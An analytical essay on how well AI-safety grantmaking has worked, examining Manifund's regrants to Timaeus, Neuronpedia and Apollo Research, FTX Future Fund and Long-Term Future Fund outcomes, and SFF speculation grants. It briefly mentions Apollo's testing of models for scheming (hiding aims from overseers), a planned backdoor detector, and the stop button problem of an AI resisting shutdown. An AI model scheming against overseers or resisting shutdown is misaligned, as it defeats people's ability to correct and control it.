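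Hoogland's team had asked for that money before the regrantors gave theirs. In its Manifund proposal, the team said it had not yet secured other funding but had sent similar, somewhat broader requests to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Timaeus had also been in planning since June.

The research seems to have gone well. Hoogland called the first project "a major success" in his final report, though he was judging his own work. The team published the two main analyses it had promised, one of a toy model and one of a mechanism that language models use to continue repeated patterns. It had not yet finished classifying the changes it found. Some basic questions were still open when Hoogland started. A commenter on the launch post asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in realistic networks. Someone on Timaeus's side replied that nobody had yet, but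 that there was reason for confidence. In its first progress report, Timaeus (2024) listed among its main uncertainties whether singular learning theory was useful in deep learning at all. By early 2025 the team could apply its central measurement to models with billions of parameters.

A second Manifund project went less smoothly. Timaeus asked for $670,000 in 2024 for four studies and received $80,680. In August 2026 Hoogland reported that one study had contributed to a paper on a different question and another had become a position paper and continuing research. Timaeus never built its proposed detector for hidden "backdoors", although other researchers later completed a similar project. The team did not attempt the fourth study. Hoogland blamed the shortage of money and changes in priorities. Such changes are normal in research, but the project is missing from the successes list.

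Central funders paid for most of Timaeus's later growth. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants totaling $1,557,000 in January 2025, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Manifund also mentions a $2 million grant from Coefficient Giving that year.

In June 2026, Timaeus joined with researchers from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute to start a nonprofit now called Resolution. It plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical and experimental work on alignment. Four of its seven founders came from Timaeus and three from the institute, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. They launched it as Sequent, but two weeks later Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a startup already had that name.

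The $160 million grant came in July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The base includes a small budget for Resolution to regrant. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet," quoted in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

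### The 53-fold return

Manifund asks what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup and they had bought shares in it. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, which it considers conservative because roughly half of the founding team came from there. It then compares that amount with the $599,700 it says Timaeus raised in 2023:

(20% × $160 million) / $599,700 ≈ 53

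A stake of about $143,000 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. Manifund concludes that this one regrant would more than pay for its whole regranting program, which has had a budget of $5.2 million to date.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on two assumptions that Manifund states. One is that all donations within a year belong to a single funding round, which probably counts against the regrantors. In a real startup, investors who committed in August would usually have paid a lower price than those who invested months later.

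Manifund also assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself each year, so its value would be proportional to the amount it raised. For example, if it sold a fifth of itself for $599,700 and later sold a fifth for $32 million, its value would have grown 53-fold. But selling new shares in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have diluted the early investors' stake each time, and Manifund doesn't account for this. If each of those three rounds sold 20% of the company, the early investors would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original stake.

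| Assumptions | Multiple | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own | 53 | $7.6m |
| Only the $108m base counts | 36 | $5.2m |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27 | $3.8m |
| Three later rounds each sell 20% | 27 | $3.9m |
| All three of these changes | 9 | $1.3m |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit, nothing else changes | 133 | $19.1m |

Under most of these assumptions, the value credited to the regrant no longer covers the cost of the whole program, although even the lowest estimate is nine times what the regrant cost. The estimate depends most on the regrant's share of the credit, which nobody can measure. Irving and his colleagues might have won a large grant without Timaeus, or Coefficient Giving might not have funded either team alone on this scale.

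The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed would have earned the same 53-fold return, because Manifund counts all of the 2023 money in one round. Their $455,400 would now be worth about $24 million. Four regrantors and a central funder backed Timaeus within a few months of each other, and the central funder gave three times as much.

### What a later grant measures

A startup's share price reflects what investors expect to earn from it, while the size of a grant to a nonprofit shows only how much a funder has agreed to spend. Resolution will spend its $160 million on salaries and computing power, and the grant will do good only if the research makes AI safer. If Resolution could do the same research for $80 million, Manifund's figure would fall by half, even though the research would be better value.

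Grants have also grown because funders have more to give. Coefficient Giving is on track to commit about three times as much to AI safety this year as in 2025. A group could therefore expect a larger grant now than a year ago, even if Coefficient's staff are no more impressed by it.

The grant is still evidence that well-informed people think highly of the team, but it is much weaker evidence about results. Resolution was only about a month old when it announced the money, and its founders wrote in their launch post that all of their research bets could fail.

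How much credit the regrants deserve also depends on what would have happened without them. Hoogland was fairly sure the regrants had played a significant role in winning the later grants, but Richardson thought those grants would probably have come anyway.

The record from autumn 2023 mostly supports Richardson. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was already considering an application from the team. It lists a $20,000 speculation grant to the organizers of that year's summit on singular learning theory, which Hoogland's group had run. Lightspeed also recommended $50,900 for a separate project on developmental interpretability, the same line of research. So several people outside Manifund were interested in the idea, and Timaeus would most likely have started without the regrants, but later. The regrants may still have helped persuade the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, who could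 see that Hubinger had put in $100,000.

The formula for counterfactual value can combine these points. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Timaeus would never have started without the regrants. Otherwise it would have started a few months later, which would have cost a tenth of its value. Suppose also that a dollar given to Resolution does as much good as $1.25 in Coefficient Giving's next-best grant. The $32 million that Manifund credits to Timaeus then does $8 million more good than the same money would have done elsewhere, and the regrants' part of that gain is

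(0.1 × $8 million) + (0.9 × $0.8 million) ≈ $1.5 million

The $7.6 million estimate is about ten times what the regrantors spent, but less than a third of the program's total cost. It leaves out any good that Timaeus's research did before the merger. The guess about Coefficient Giving's next-best grant also matters a great deal. If that grant would have done as much good as Resolution, the $160 million adds nothing to the value of the regrants, but Manifund's method would still give $7.6 million.

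### Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom

Chen's $2,500 grant to Neuronpedia in July 2023 is a better example than Timaeus of a regrantor funding a project that others had not. By Manifund's account, it was the first money the project had received. Neuronpedia is also missing from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list for that autumn. The project started as a game and became a set of open-source tools for studying the inside of AI models. Manifund reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used these tools. The Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other funders later supported the project.

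Chen made a tiny, speculative grant to a developer with an interesting idea. The grant turned out well, but Chen could not have foreseen the tools because the plan he funded was for something else. A central funder could have made the same grant, but investigating it for several days would have cost more in staff time than the grant itself.

Joseph Bloom was a more obvious candidate. In the same month, Abramovitch gave him $25,000 for six months of independent research on how models work internally. Bloom already maintained TransformerLens, a leading software package for such research, taught on a training program, and had a strong recommendation from Neel Nanda. A donor with no ties to Manifund gave him another $25,000 through its website.

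According to Manifund, that period led to SAE Lens, a software library for breaking a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret, and to a collaboration with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a related project. Bloom also began working with Neuronpedia, and he now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Lightspeed recommended $52,000 that year for a project listed as "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study," which was probably his. If so, he would have had some money without the regrant, though perhaps later. The tools have not always attracted enough money since. In July and August 2025, Nanda, Kidd and Chen gave a total of about $18,000 to keep TransformerLens going, and Nanda gave about $7,000 toward SAE Lens and related projects. Widely used software can be hard to fund because each user expects someone else to pay for it, and small regrants seem well suited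 to filling these funding gaps.

### Apollo Research

Three regrantors gave Apollo Research $335,000 between August and December 2023. Apollo had launched that May with eight people to test whether AI models scheme, meaning they hide their real aims from the people overseeing them. It has since grown to about forty people and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund credits it with the first empirical evaluations for scheming.

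Manifund admits that its regrant to Apollo is less exciting than some of its others, because Apollo had already received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Those central funders had found Apollo and accepted most of the early risk. The regrantors supplied about 14% of the combined total, which may have let Apollo hire sooner. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lists $490,000 in speculation grants to Apollo in the second half of 2023, so the regrantors were not its only source of fast money then.

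Manifund puts the return on this regrant at about tenfold, based on its own estimate that Apollo raised around $20 million from investors in 2026. These investors may care more about Apollo's future profits than its effect on safety. Even if the figure is accurate, the regrantors don't get credit for finding Apollo, because central funders found it first.

### Some less famous regrants

The largest regrant highlighted in Manifund's 2023 review was $400,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner to junior researchers whom Ethan Perez was mentoring through MATS. It paid for computing power and other costs, and is not among Manifund's six successes. Aschenbrenner gave half at first and the rest two months later, after seeing the researchers' progress. He expected much of the benefit to come from the researchers gaining skills, which is hard to trace. The grant was nearly three times the size of the one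 to Timaeus, so a full review of the program would need to find out what those researchers did next.

Gavriel Kleinwaks, a regrantor who worked on biosecurity, gave $41,700 for a proposal to the UK government on detecting pathogens and disinfecting air with ultraviolet light. The team needed the money quickly to meet an October deadline. Joel Becker had suggested the grant but didn't contribute because of a conflict of interest. Kleinwaks saw a good chance of winning the government's support for the cost of one proposal. Manifund's later reviews don't mention whether the government agreed, though that should be easy to check.

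Becker and another regrantor, Renan Araujo, also gave $1,500 each for a study of China's national computer emergency response team. They had set up a small scholarship for people who were from China or had lived there, and invited nine candidates a trusted contact had recommended. Manifund praised this as the kind of initiative it hopes for from regrantors, but it has not reported what the study found.

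Another small regrant has a clearer result. Araujo matched a $5,000 donation to Esben Kran, a co-founder of Apart Research, for five international hackathons on AI safety. Araujo had helped run an earlier one and thought it was good at attracting new people to the field. Regrantors gave Apart far more in the 2025 cycle, so they evidently still thought well of its work.

Richardson followed up a $9,000 regrant to Gavin Leech for a 2024 overview of technical AI safety research. Nanda and Kidd paid for a basic version, and an Open Philanthropy staff member who saw Manifund's post about the proposal arranged another $5,000. The overview came out that December and was about as thorough as the previous year's edition, but it got roughly half as many votes on the LessWrong forum. Leech never produced the polished version he had planned for policymakers and kept the spare money for the next edition.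 Richardson would still have endorsed the grant had he known all this in advance, but Nanda was less sure it was especially good.

For several projects, Manifund supplied only a small part of the money. Lucy Farnik's page on Manifund's website shows small donations toward her salary as a PhD student in interpretability, including one of $1,000 and one of $150. The page also includes her report on her results and how her plans changed. Lightspeed recommended $60,000 for her research. It also recommended grants for Holly Elmore's campaign for an AI moratorium and for Lantern Bioworks. Chen had supported both projects from his own regranting budget after they applied through Manifund's website. Regrantors and Lightspeed's evaluators evidently often considered the same people, even for fairly obscure projects.

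### Can a few successes prove the program's value?

Manifund argues that a handful of successes is enough to show that its program is worthwhile, since giving is hits-based. That holds if one grant does more good than all the program's money would have done elsewhere, even if every other grant achieved nothing. But any harm done by a grant would have to be subtracted from the total, so it matters whether Richardson's worry about the Epoch AI benchmark was justified.

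The successes must also have improved AI safety substantially, and the regrants must have made a real difference to them. Timaeus has clearly grown, but nobody yet knows how much safer its research will make AI, and the regrants probably only made its work happen sooner. Neuronpedia may owe more to its regrant, but the dollar value of free software that researchers use is no easier to estimate. Long was already an established expert, and ChinaTalk's founder had already won a grant from another funder. These cases make it plausible that regranting was worth its cost, but they don't prove it, as Manifund claims they do.

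It is even harder to show this way whether regrantors chose better than another funder would have, because that funder may have successes of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $21.3 million in its autumn 2023 round, including Lightspeed's grants. By Manifund's method, the round's stake in Timaeus would now be worth about $24 million, so this one grant would also be worth more than the entire round of central grantmaking was expected to distribute.

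Manifund does better when grants are compared as shares of total funding. Timaeus, which succeeded, received about 7% of the $2.0 million that Manifund granted in 2023 and only 2% of the money in the fund's round. But that is a single project, and most of its Manifund money came from Hubinger, who had mentored its founder.

Luck could also produce a list of successes like Manifund's. Manifund funded 54 projects in 2023. Suppose that any sensible-looking project has a 5% chance of becoming a notable success. A funder that chose 54 such projects at random would expect two or three successes and would have a 94% chance of at least one. If the chance were 10%, it would expect five or six. Many of the recipients were already promising when regrantors found them, so it is hard to estimate how many successes regrantors with no special skill would have had.

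Manifund similarly cautions donors against supporting another fund just because it once gave to MATS, since the first donation to MATS was worth far more than a donation today. By the same reasoning, Apollo Research's success is little evidence of good judgment by the regrantors who joined after the first $2 million.

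## Comparisons with central funders

We can't tell from Manifund's record whether a central funder would have chosen better, because nobody knows what one would have done with the same money. The closest comparison comes from the FTX Future Fund, which in 2022 made grants through regrantors, an open call and its own staff, all within about four months. The same people then judged all three programs.

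### The Future Fund's three programs

The fund wanted to learn how to give away large sums well. According to Beckstead and colleagues, it piloted regranting with 20 people in late February 2022, expanded to more than 100 in early April and set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. At least 50 other people became "grant recommenders," who could propose grants on a short form but had no budgets. The fund partly randomized who took part in which version. It also ran a three-week open call starting on February 28, and staff funded projects they came across themselves.

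The table shows the results by mid-June, across all the fund's causes, which included biosecurity and economic growth as well as AI.

| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31m | About $26m | $73m |
| Average size | $185,000 | $380,000 | $2.9m |
| Under $50,000 | 110 | 6 | 3 |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| AI grants | 60 | 15 | 1 |
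| Money for AI | $11m | $5m | $5m |
| AI share of money | 35% | 19% | 7% |

Regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants and accounted for about half of its AI money. Staff made only one AI grant outside the other two programs, so the fund's record allows almost no comparison between regrantors and staff who seek out AI safety projects.

The staff-led grants also differed in kind. They included a $10 million investment in a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine. Another $15 million, about a fifth of the staff-led money, went to Longview Philanthropy to make its own grants. Beckstead and colleagues called this a further experiment with regranting, through an organization instead of individuals.

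The regrantors' AI grants were mostly small. They included $42,600 for Andi Peng and $37,500 for Thomas Kwa to do safety research, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for students' summer projects, mainly in AI safety. One larger grant, of up to $490,000, paid for a nine-week course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students. The open call's AI money was more concentrated. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million of the $5 million for himself, his students and his collaborators to work on alignment theory.

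### The staff's verdicts

The fund's staff were most excited about regranting. They thought the open call had gone somewhat worse than expected, though still well enough to be worth the time and money. Staff-led grants had gone about as expected.

These verdicts are relative to what the staff hoped for from each program. They hoped the open call would attract founders from outside their usual circles and produce projects that could grow enormously, and it mostly did neither. They hoped regranting would bring them unfamiliar projects without much waste, and it did better than they expected. Because their hopes for regranting were more modest, it could have exceeded them and still produced worse grants than the open call.

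Staff directly compared the quality of the grants only once, when they said regrants seemed "about as good" as what they were funding in other ways. They published no scores to support this. They had also screened every regrant for harm and conflicts of interest, so the comparison excluded some of the regrantors' worst choices.

The staff may have been biased, but it isn't clear in which direction. They had designed the regranting program and wanted it to work. But they had also chosen the staff-led grants and made the final decisions in the open call, so they had reason to think well of those grants too.

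Their verdict also covers only the minority of regrantors who had made grants. These regrantors may have had better projects in mind than the others, or more confidence in their judgement, so a funder that pressed the others to spend their budgets might have got worse grants.

### How much time regranting saved

The team spent less than half as much time per dollar on regranting as on the open call. Regrants were also smaller on average, so the team spent less than a quarter as much time on each one as on each open-call grant, according to the figures in the table.

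Part of the difference came from how the fund ran the open call. It received about 25 applications for every grant it made, and it had promised to decide on most of them within 14 days. Most applications had little to do with its goals and were easy to reject. Staff and their advisers spent much of their time debating borderline cases.

The published figures suggest that many of those debates changed little. A first reviewer gave 20% of applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund eventually supported 18% of these. They account for about 61 of the 69 grants, and the other eight or so came from the roughly 1,360 applications that scored below 6. If the fund had rejected those applications after the first review, it would have saved a good deal of work and lost only a few grants, although one of them could have been a great success.

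Beckstead and colleagues planned to spend less time on borderline applications if they repeated the call, and to rely more on outside contractors or regrantors as reviewers. So regranting saved time compared with a first call that the staff already knew how to improve. A second round of regranting would probably have taken less time too, since much of the work was in designing the program.

The published figures for time per dollar covered only the fund's own team. A related claim was that other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as the open call. In the comments, Dominik Peters asked whether this accounted for regrantors' time, and nobody from the fund answered him there. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that applicants' time also matters, and that an open call probably takes much more of it.

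If each of the 1,700 applicants spent five hours on their application, they spent 8,500 hours altogether, or about 123 hours for each grant made. The regrantors could have spent 50 hours on each of their 168 grants and still used slightly less time in total. Regranting might therefore have taken less time overall, even counting the regrantors' hours, but nobody recorded the hours needed to check this.

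### Would staff have made the same grants?

The staff estimated that they would probably have backed about 80% of the regrants, by value, if they had heard of the projects, but they thought they would have missed most of them. On these estimates, regrantors changed more than a fifth of the decisions. For example, if staff had come across projects worth 40% of the money and approved 80% of that, they would have made only about a third of the regrants, by value, on their own.

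The figure also provides very little evidence about small grants, because eleven regrants of $500,000 or more accounted for about $23 million of the $31 million. The 110 regrants under $50,000 totaled only about $2 million.

If staff would have refused all 110 small grants and approved everything else, the figure would have been about 94%. If they would have refused only the largest regrant that Beckstead and colleagues list, $5 million for the nonprofit Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, it would have been about 84%. So an 80% figure is possible whether staff would have approved every small regrant or none of them. Small grants matter most for judging a program like Manifund's, because its regrants average about $14,000.

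The grants in the other 20%, which staff might have refused if deciding alone, would be a better test of the regrantors' judgement, but the fund did not say which grants these were. If they turned out as well as the rest, that would be evidence that regrantors saw something the staff had missed, while the failure of most of them would support the staff's doubts.

### After the collapse

The fund planned to review the quality of the regrants more systematically after the trial ended. It was also developing a standard method for estimating the cost-effectiveness of all its grants. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund's team resigned. No later review of the regrants appears to exist.

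Even the Future Fund's lifetime giving is uncertain. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Future Fund* puts it at around $100 million, although the fund had already reported $132 million in June. The lower figure may leave out grants the fund never paid or never made public.

Anyone reviewing the grants now would also have to allow for FTX's collapse, since a project could have failed because its money disappeared, even if the regrantor chose well. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reports that one recipient whose money never arrived had to leave a doctoral program at Cambridge. Others had been paid but feared they would have to return the money, because US law allows a bankrupt company to reclaim some payments from the 90 days before it files. For FTX, that period began in mid-August. By then staff had finished most of the open call, but regrantors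 were still spending their budgets, so the regrants may have suffered more.

The funders' choices overlapped closely in the case of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company co-founded by Austin Chen. Linch Zhang, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a central fund, recommended a $200,000 grant to the company in February 2022. By Chen's account, Zhang then led the Future Fund's investment in it as a regrantor, beginning with an offer in March. The Future Fund lists that investment at $1 million.

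Manifold also applied directly to the Future Fund that March. Chen recalls that the company set up a charity to receive the resulting $500,000 grant, and that this charity became Manifund. An ordinary grant application therefore helped create the largest regranting program in AI safety.

### How 23 Long-Term Future Fund grants turned out

The best outcome review of a central funder's grants is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Sempere, an outsider working alone, looked up every grant from the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds except five, worth $195,000, where he saw a possible conflict of interest. The recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

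Sempere searched for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, but did not contact most recipients. He aimed for about 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He then compared what he found with what the fund could have expected.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
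| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%. He found it disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving.

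Other ways of counting give quite different rates. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. The rate rises to 65% if the six grants with very little information are left out, and to 74% if all six are counted as successes. The sample is also small. Even if every verdict is right and the 23 grants are a random sample of the fund's grants, 11 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 67%.

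The grants with little information matter a great deal because they were larger, averaging about $48,000 against about $30,000 for the six that beat expectations. Sempere first took the lack of information as a sign of failure. After following up on some of the grants, he thought some recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

He published only two of his 23 assessments because he worried about embarrassing people who had taken reasonable risks, and because some of his judgements might be wrong. He shared the rest with some of the fund's managers, and several found them at least somewhat useful.

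Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected and thought that even 30 cents per view would have been cheap. But he could not measure whether viewers became researchers or donors, or whether the videos changed society more broadly, which he considered the real test.

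The other published assessment covers a $50,000 grant to a community center in Moscow for people interested in effective altruism and rationality. Sempere doesn't speak Russian and relied on the organizer, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who said the money had kept the center open until it became financially independent in 2020. The center then moved its events online. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected. He also thought the case for the center's impact was much the same as three years earlier, so a project could get this rating just by staying open.

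Both examples show that the table measures how grants did relative to expectations as much as how successful they were. An ambitious project could disappoint even if it did more good than a risky project whose modest result counted as a success because nobody expected much from it. Neither grant was for technical safety research, which Timaeus and many other regrant recipients do.

Sempere also noticed that people who had already done similar work did much better than newcomers. This gives some support for regrantors funding people they have worked with, since they have seen that earlier work. It is also a reason to be careful with success rates, because a funder can raise its rate by choosing people with a record, even if it misses newcomers who would have achieved more.

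The fund's own managers sometimes reviewed their grants too. In Bergal and colleagues, Zhang wrote in June 2023 that Manifold was doing as well as he had expected or moderately better, but that he had become less certain of the grant's value, partly because $200,000 meant more to the field after FTX's collapse. He was also unsure about $71,000 he had recommended for work on US regulation of prediction markets, though he still considered it a good decision given what he knew at the time. Despite his doubts, Oliver Habryka ranked the fund's grants to Alexander Turner among its best in recent years.

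The managers are open about their doubts in these notes, but they were judging their own choices, and the report includes notes for only a few of its 327 grants.

### The $100,000 video game

The best-known criticism of the Long-Term Future Fund's results concerns one grant, $100,000 to Lone Pine Games in July 2022. The grant was to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, found no sign of the game online almost two years later. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, and had since abandoned it.

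Nicolae argued that the game would have been a poor use of money even if the company had finished it, because Miles had already explained the problem in popular videos. Nicolae wrote that the same sum could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives. Nicolae also mentioned other disappointing grants, mostly to online creators who had made very little, people changing careers, and independent researchers who had published no papers, but didn't name them or say how many there were, so readers could not tell whether the game was typical.

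Habryka, who had evaluated the application, agreed in the comments that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He said the fund had made it because money was unusually plentiful in 2022, thanks partly to FTX, and good projects were hard to find. His other reason was that most early software projects produce nothing, so a funder that supports them has to accept many failures. He estimated that $100,000 buys only two to five months of engineering time at market salaries.

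The fund's figures are consistent with the explanation about money. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the higher standard the fund adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants it made earlier that year. The previous, lower standard explains why the fund might have accepted a weaker project, but not why it paid the full amount without requiring progress along the way.

One commenter distinguished the risk that a game won't change people's minds from the risk that it will never get made. A funder has to take the first risk because nobody can reliably predict whether a game will change minds. The second risk should be much smaller, so a high rate of games that never get made would suggest poor vetting, whatever one thinks of hits-based giving.

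A fund manager replied that he believed the recipients had worked the hours they had promised. The fund had not paid them in stages, though it had done so for other grants. He said he would try to tie payments to specific results if he made a similar grant again, but that agreeing on those results could double the time the fund spent on an application. Leopold Aschenbrenner used a simpler version as a Manifund regrantor, paying his grant to MATS researchers in two halves.

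The managers also disagreed about what a successful game would have been worth. One of Habryka's colleagues pointed to a free game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. He knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it. Habryka knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Since managers at the same fund can disagree even about a game that already exists, a success rate will depend heavily on who judges success.

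Nicolae called for a thorough review of the fund's past grants. Managers agreed they should publish more such reviews. One said the fund had already commissioned some evaluation work but had been unhappy with the results, and that better reviews should be a priority for the second half of 2024. The fund closed two years later, and no full review of its outcomes appears to have followed.

Another manager explained why donors should not expect the kind of analysis GiveWell does. The fund's average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was over $5 million, so the fund could not spend nearly as long on each one. Reviewing grants afterwards raises the same problem. Checking a $5,000 travel grant properly could cost as much as the grant, so it makes sense to review a sample of small grants rather than all of them.

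### Other central funders

In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate effectively, examined the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy. Its researchers looked mainly at how each fund made decisions. They thought the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants and a good basic process, but should record its reasons better and reply to applicants faster. At Longview, they mostly saw solid processes working as intended.

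Giving What We Can's researchers found no clear reason to prefer either fund for an extra dollar, so they recommended both and planned to give each half the budget of Giving What We Can's own fund for reducing catastrophic risks. This isn't evidence that the two funds were equally good, because the researchers spent only about ten working days on each organization, including planning and discussions with its staff, and did not measure how past grants had turned out. But they had seen more of each fund's reasoning than an ordinary donor could, and still could not tell which fund made better grants. They did not examine any regranting program.

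Coefficient Giving has more data because it tracks its investigators' forecasts about their grants. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the example of a 70% chance that a recipient will reach a certain milestone within a year. Open Philanthropy, as the organization was then called, warned that the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and that the scored forecasts were not a random sample.

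Such forecasts cover all of its causes and test whether staff know how likely projects are to succeed, not whether they choose the best ones. An investigator who makes ten grants, gives each a 10% chance of success and sees one succeed has forecast perfectly, and so has one who gives ten weaker projects a 90% chance each and sees nine reach their easy milestones. A donor would need to know how much good each success did to tell which investigator made better grants.

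Coefficient Giving also publishes success stories. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* cites MATS, which reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. This is impressive, but MATS collected the figure itself and admits only 4% to 7% of applicants. Some of the people it chose would have entered the field anyway.

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published individual scores for all its AI safety grants. A review of these grants would have to leave out most of the money for now. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to its AI safety work in 2024, but $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. If it reaches the $1 billion it expects for 2026, about two-thirds of the money from 2024 through 2026 will have gone to projects that have barely started.

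### Success rates and chosen successes

Sempere's figures and Manifund's measure different things, so they do not show that the Long-Term Future Fund chose better grants than Manifund's regrantors. In Sempere's sample, 41% of the money went to grants that did at least as well as expected. The grants behind Manifund's six successes received about $741,000, or 24% of what its regrantors gave before the 2025 cycle.

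| Review | Which grants | Who judged them | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Six of the best in hindsight | Manifund, with help from Claude | Becoming an outstanding project |
| Sempere | Two whole rounds, minus conflicts | One outsider | Doing at least as well as expected |
| Nicolae | One striking failure | One outsider | Releasing a worthwhile game |
| Beckstead and colleagues | All grants, in general terms | The fund's staff | Looking promising within months |

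Sempere counted ordinary successes, such as the Moscow center, that would not have made Manifund's list. Manifund has not said how many of its other regrants did roughly what their regrantors hoped, so the true share could easily be above or below Sempere's 48%.

Equally good funders can look very different just because of which grants get reported. Suppose two funders each make 100 grants, of which five are outstanding, 35 satisfactory and 60 disappointing. One tells donors about its five best grants. A reviewer examines all of the other's grants and reports that 60% were disappointing. Donors would probably prefer the first funder, although the second did just as well.

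The Long-Term Future Fund could also compile an attractive list of successes. It gave $316,000 to MATS in June 2022, long before Coefficient Giving cited the program as a success. It also backed Turner repeatedly, and its early grant to Manifold helped support the founders whose company later led to Manifund. A critic could make Manifund look bad just as easily by writing only about the Timaeus detector that nobody on the team built, or the policymakers' report that Gavin Leech never finished.

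Even complete data on both track records might not help a donor choose today. The Long-Term Future Fund decided not to pass its name to the new team partly because its outgoing lead thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If he is right, Sempere's results are evidence about the few people who managed the fund in 2018 and 2019. Manifund's early successes are likewise better evidence about Evan Hubinger and the other regrantors who chose them than about someone who receives a first budget in 2026.

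## Rewarding grantmakers for how their picks turn out

If a track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, donors could give their money to people with good track records. Nobody would need to know in advance who the good judges were, because a regranting program could start with regrantors of mixed ability, give each a small budget, and then move money toward those whose grants turned out well.

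Suppose good judges hold a quarter of a program's money, and every regrantor spends their whole budget each year. The program then sets new budgets so that good judges get twice as much per dollar granted as other regrantors. The good judges' share of the money rises to 40% after one year, 57% after two and 73% after three.

Rewarding regrantors for their results works only if those results arrive soon enough to affect the next budgets. The score also has to reflect how good the grants were, or money will shift toward regrantors who are good at something other than picking grants. Each regrantor also has to make enough grants to distinguish skill from luck. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants are the most developed attempt to meet these conditions in AI safety.

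### How a speculation grant changes a budget

The fund started with about 20 volunteers and $4 million in 2022, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 it had about 40 "Speculators" with roughly $20 million between them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* explains the method with an imaginary Speculator, Alice, who funds an imaginary Beta Institute:

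1. Alice has a budget of $200,000. She never receives the money. Her budget is an entry in a spreadsheet showing how much the fund plans to let her recommend.
2. The Beta Institute submits a full application, and Alice recommends a grant of $50,000. The fund makes the grant, in principle as soon as a week after the request, and her budget falls to $150,000.
3. The fund records a non-binding "impact future" in Alice's name. Its value depends on a later evaluation, as the value of a futures contract depends on a later price, but it can only change her budget.
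4. Evaluators in the next S-process round value the institute along with the other applicants. The software counts the most valuable dollar in the round as $1 and works out what Alice's $50,000 was worth on that scale. In the example, the answer is $33,000.
5. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the program, decides how much new budget to give out for all the speculation grants in the round. In the example he chooses three times their combined value, so Alice's grant earns her 3 × $33,000 = $99,000.
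6. Alice's new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

The Beta Institute keeps its $50,000 whatever the evaluators recommend. It receives another $70,000 if they recommend a total of $120,000, but nothing more if they recommend $30,000.

Alice's budget grew even though her grant was worth only two-thirds as much per dollar as the best-spent money in the round. With a multiplier of three, any grant worth more than a third as much per dollar as the best-spent money increases a Speculator's budget, but nobody's budget could grow if the multiplier were one. So an increase is a sign of good judgement only if it is larger than other Speculators' increases.

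The method may also favor recipients that could use a lot more money. Suppose an evaluator thinks the first dollar would do equal good at two projects. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $50,000 for the small project and at $500,000 for the large one. If each project gets $50,000, the average dollar does 50% as much good as the first at the small project and 95% as much at the large one. Evaluators can correct for this by giving the small project a flatter curve. But a Speculator who doubts they will has a reason to avoid small projects, which most need someone to notice them.

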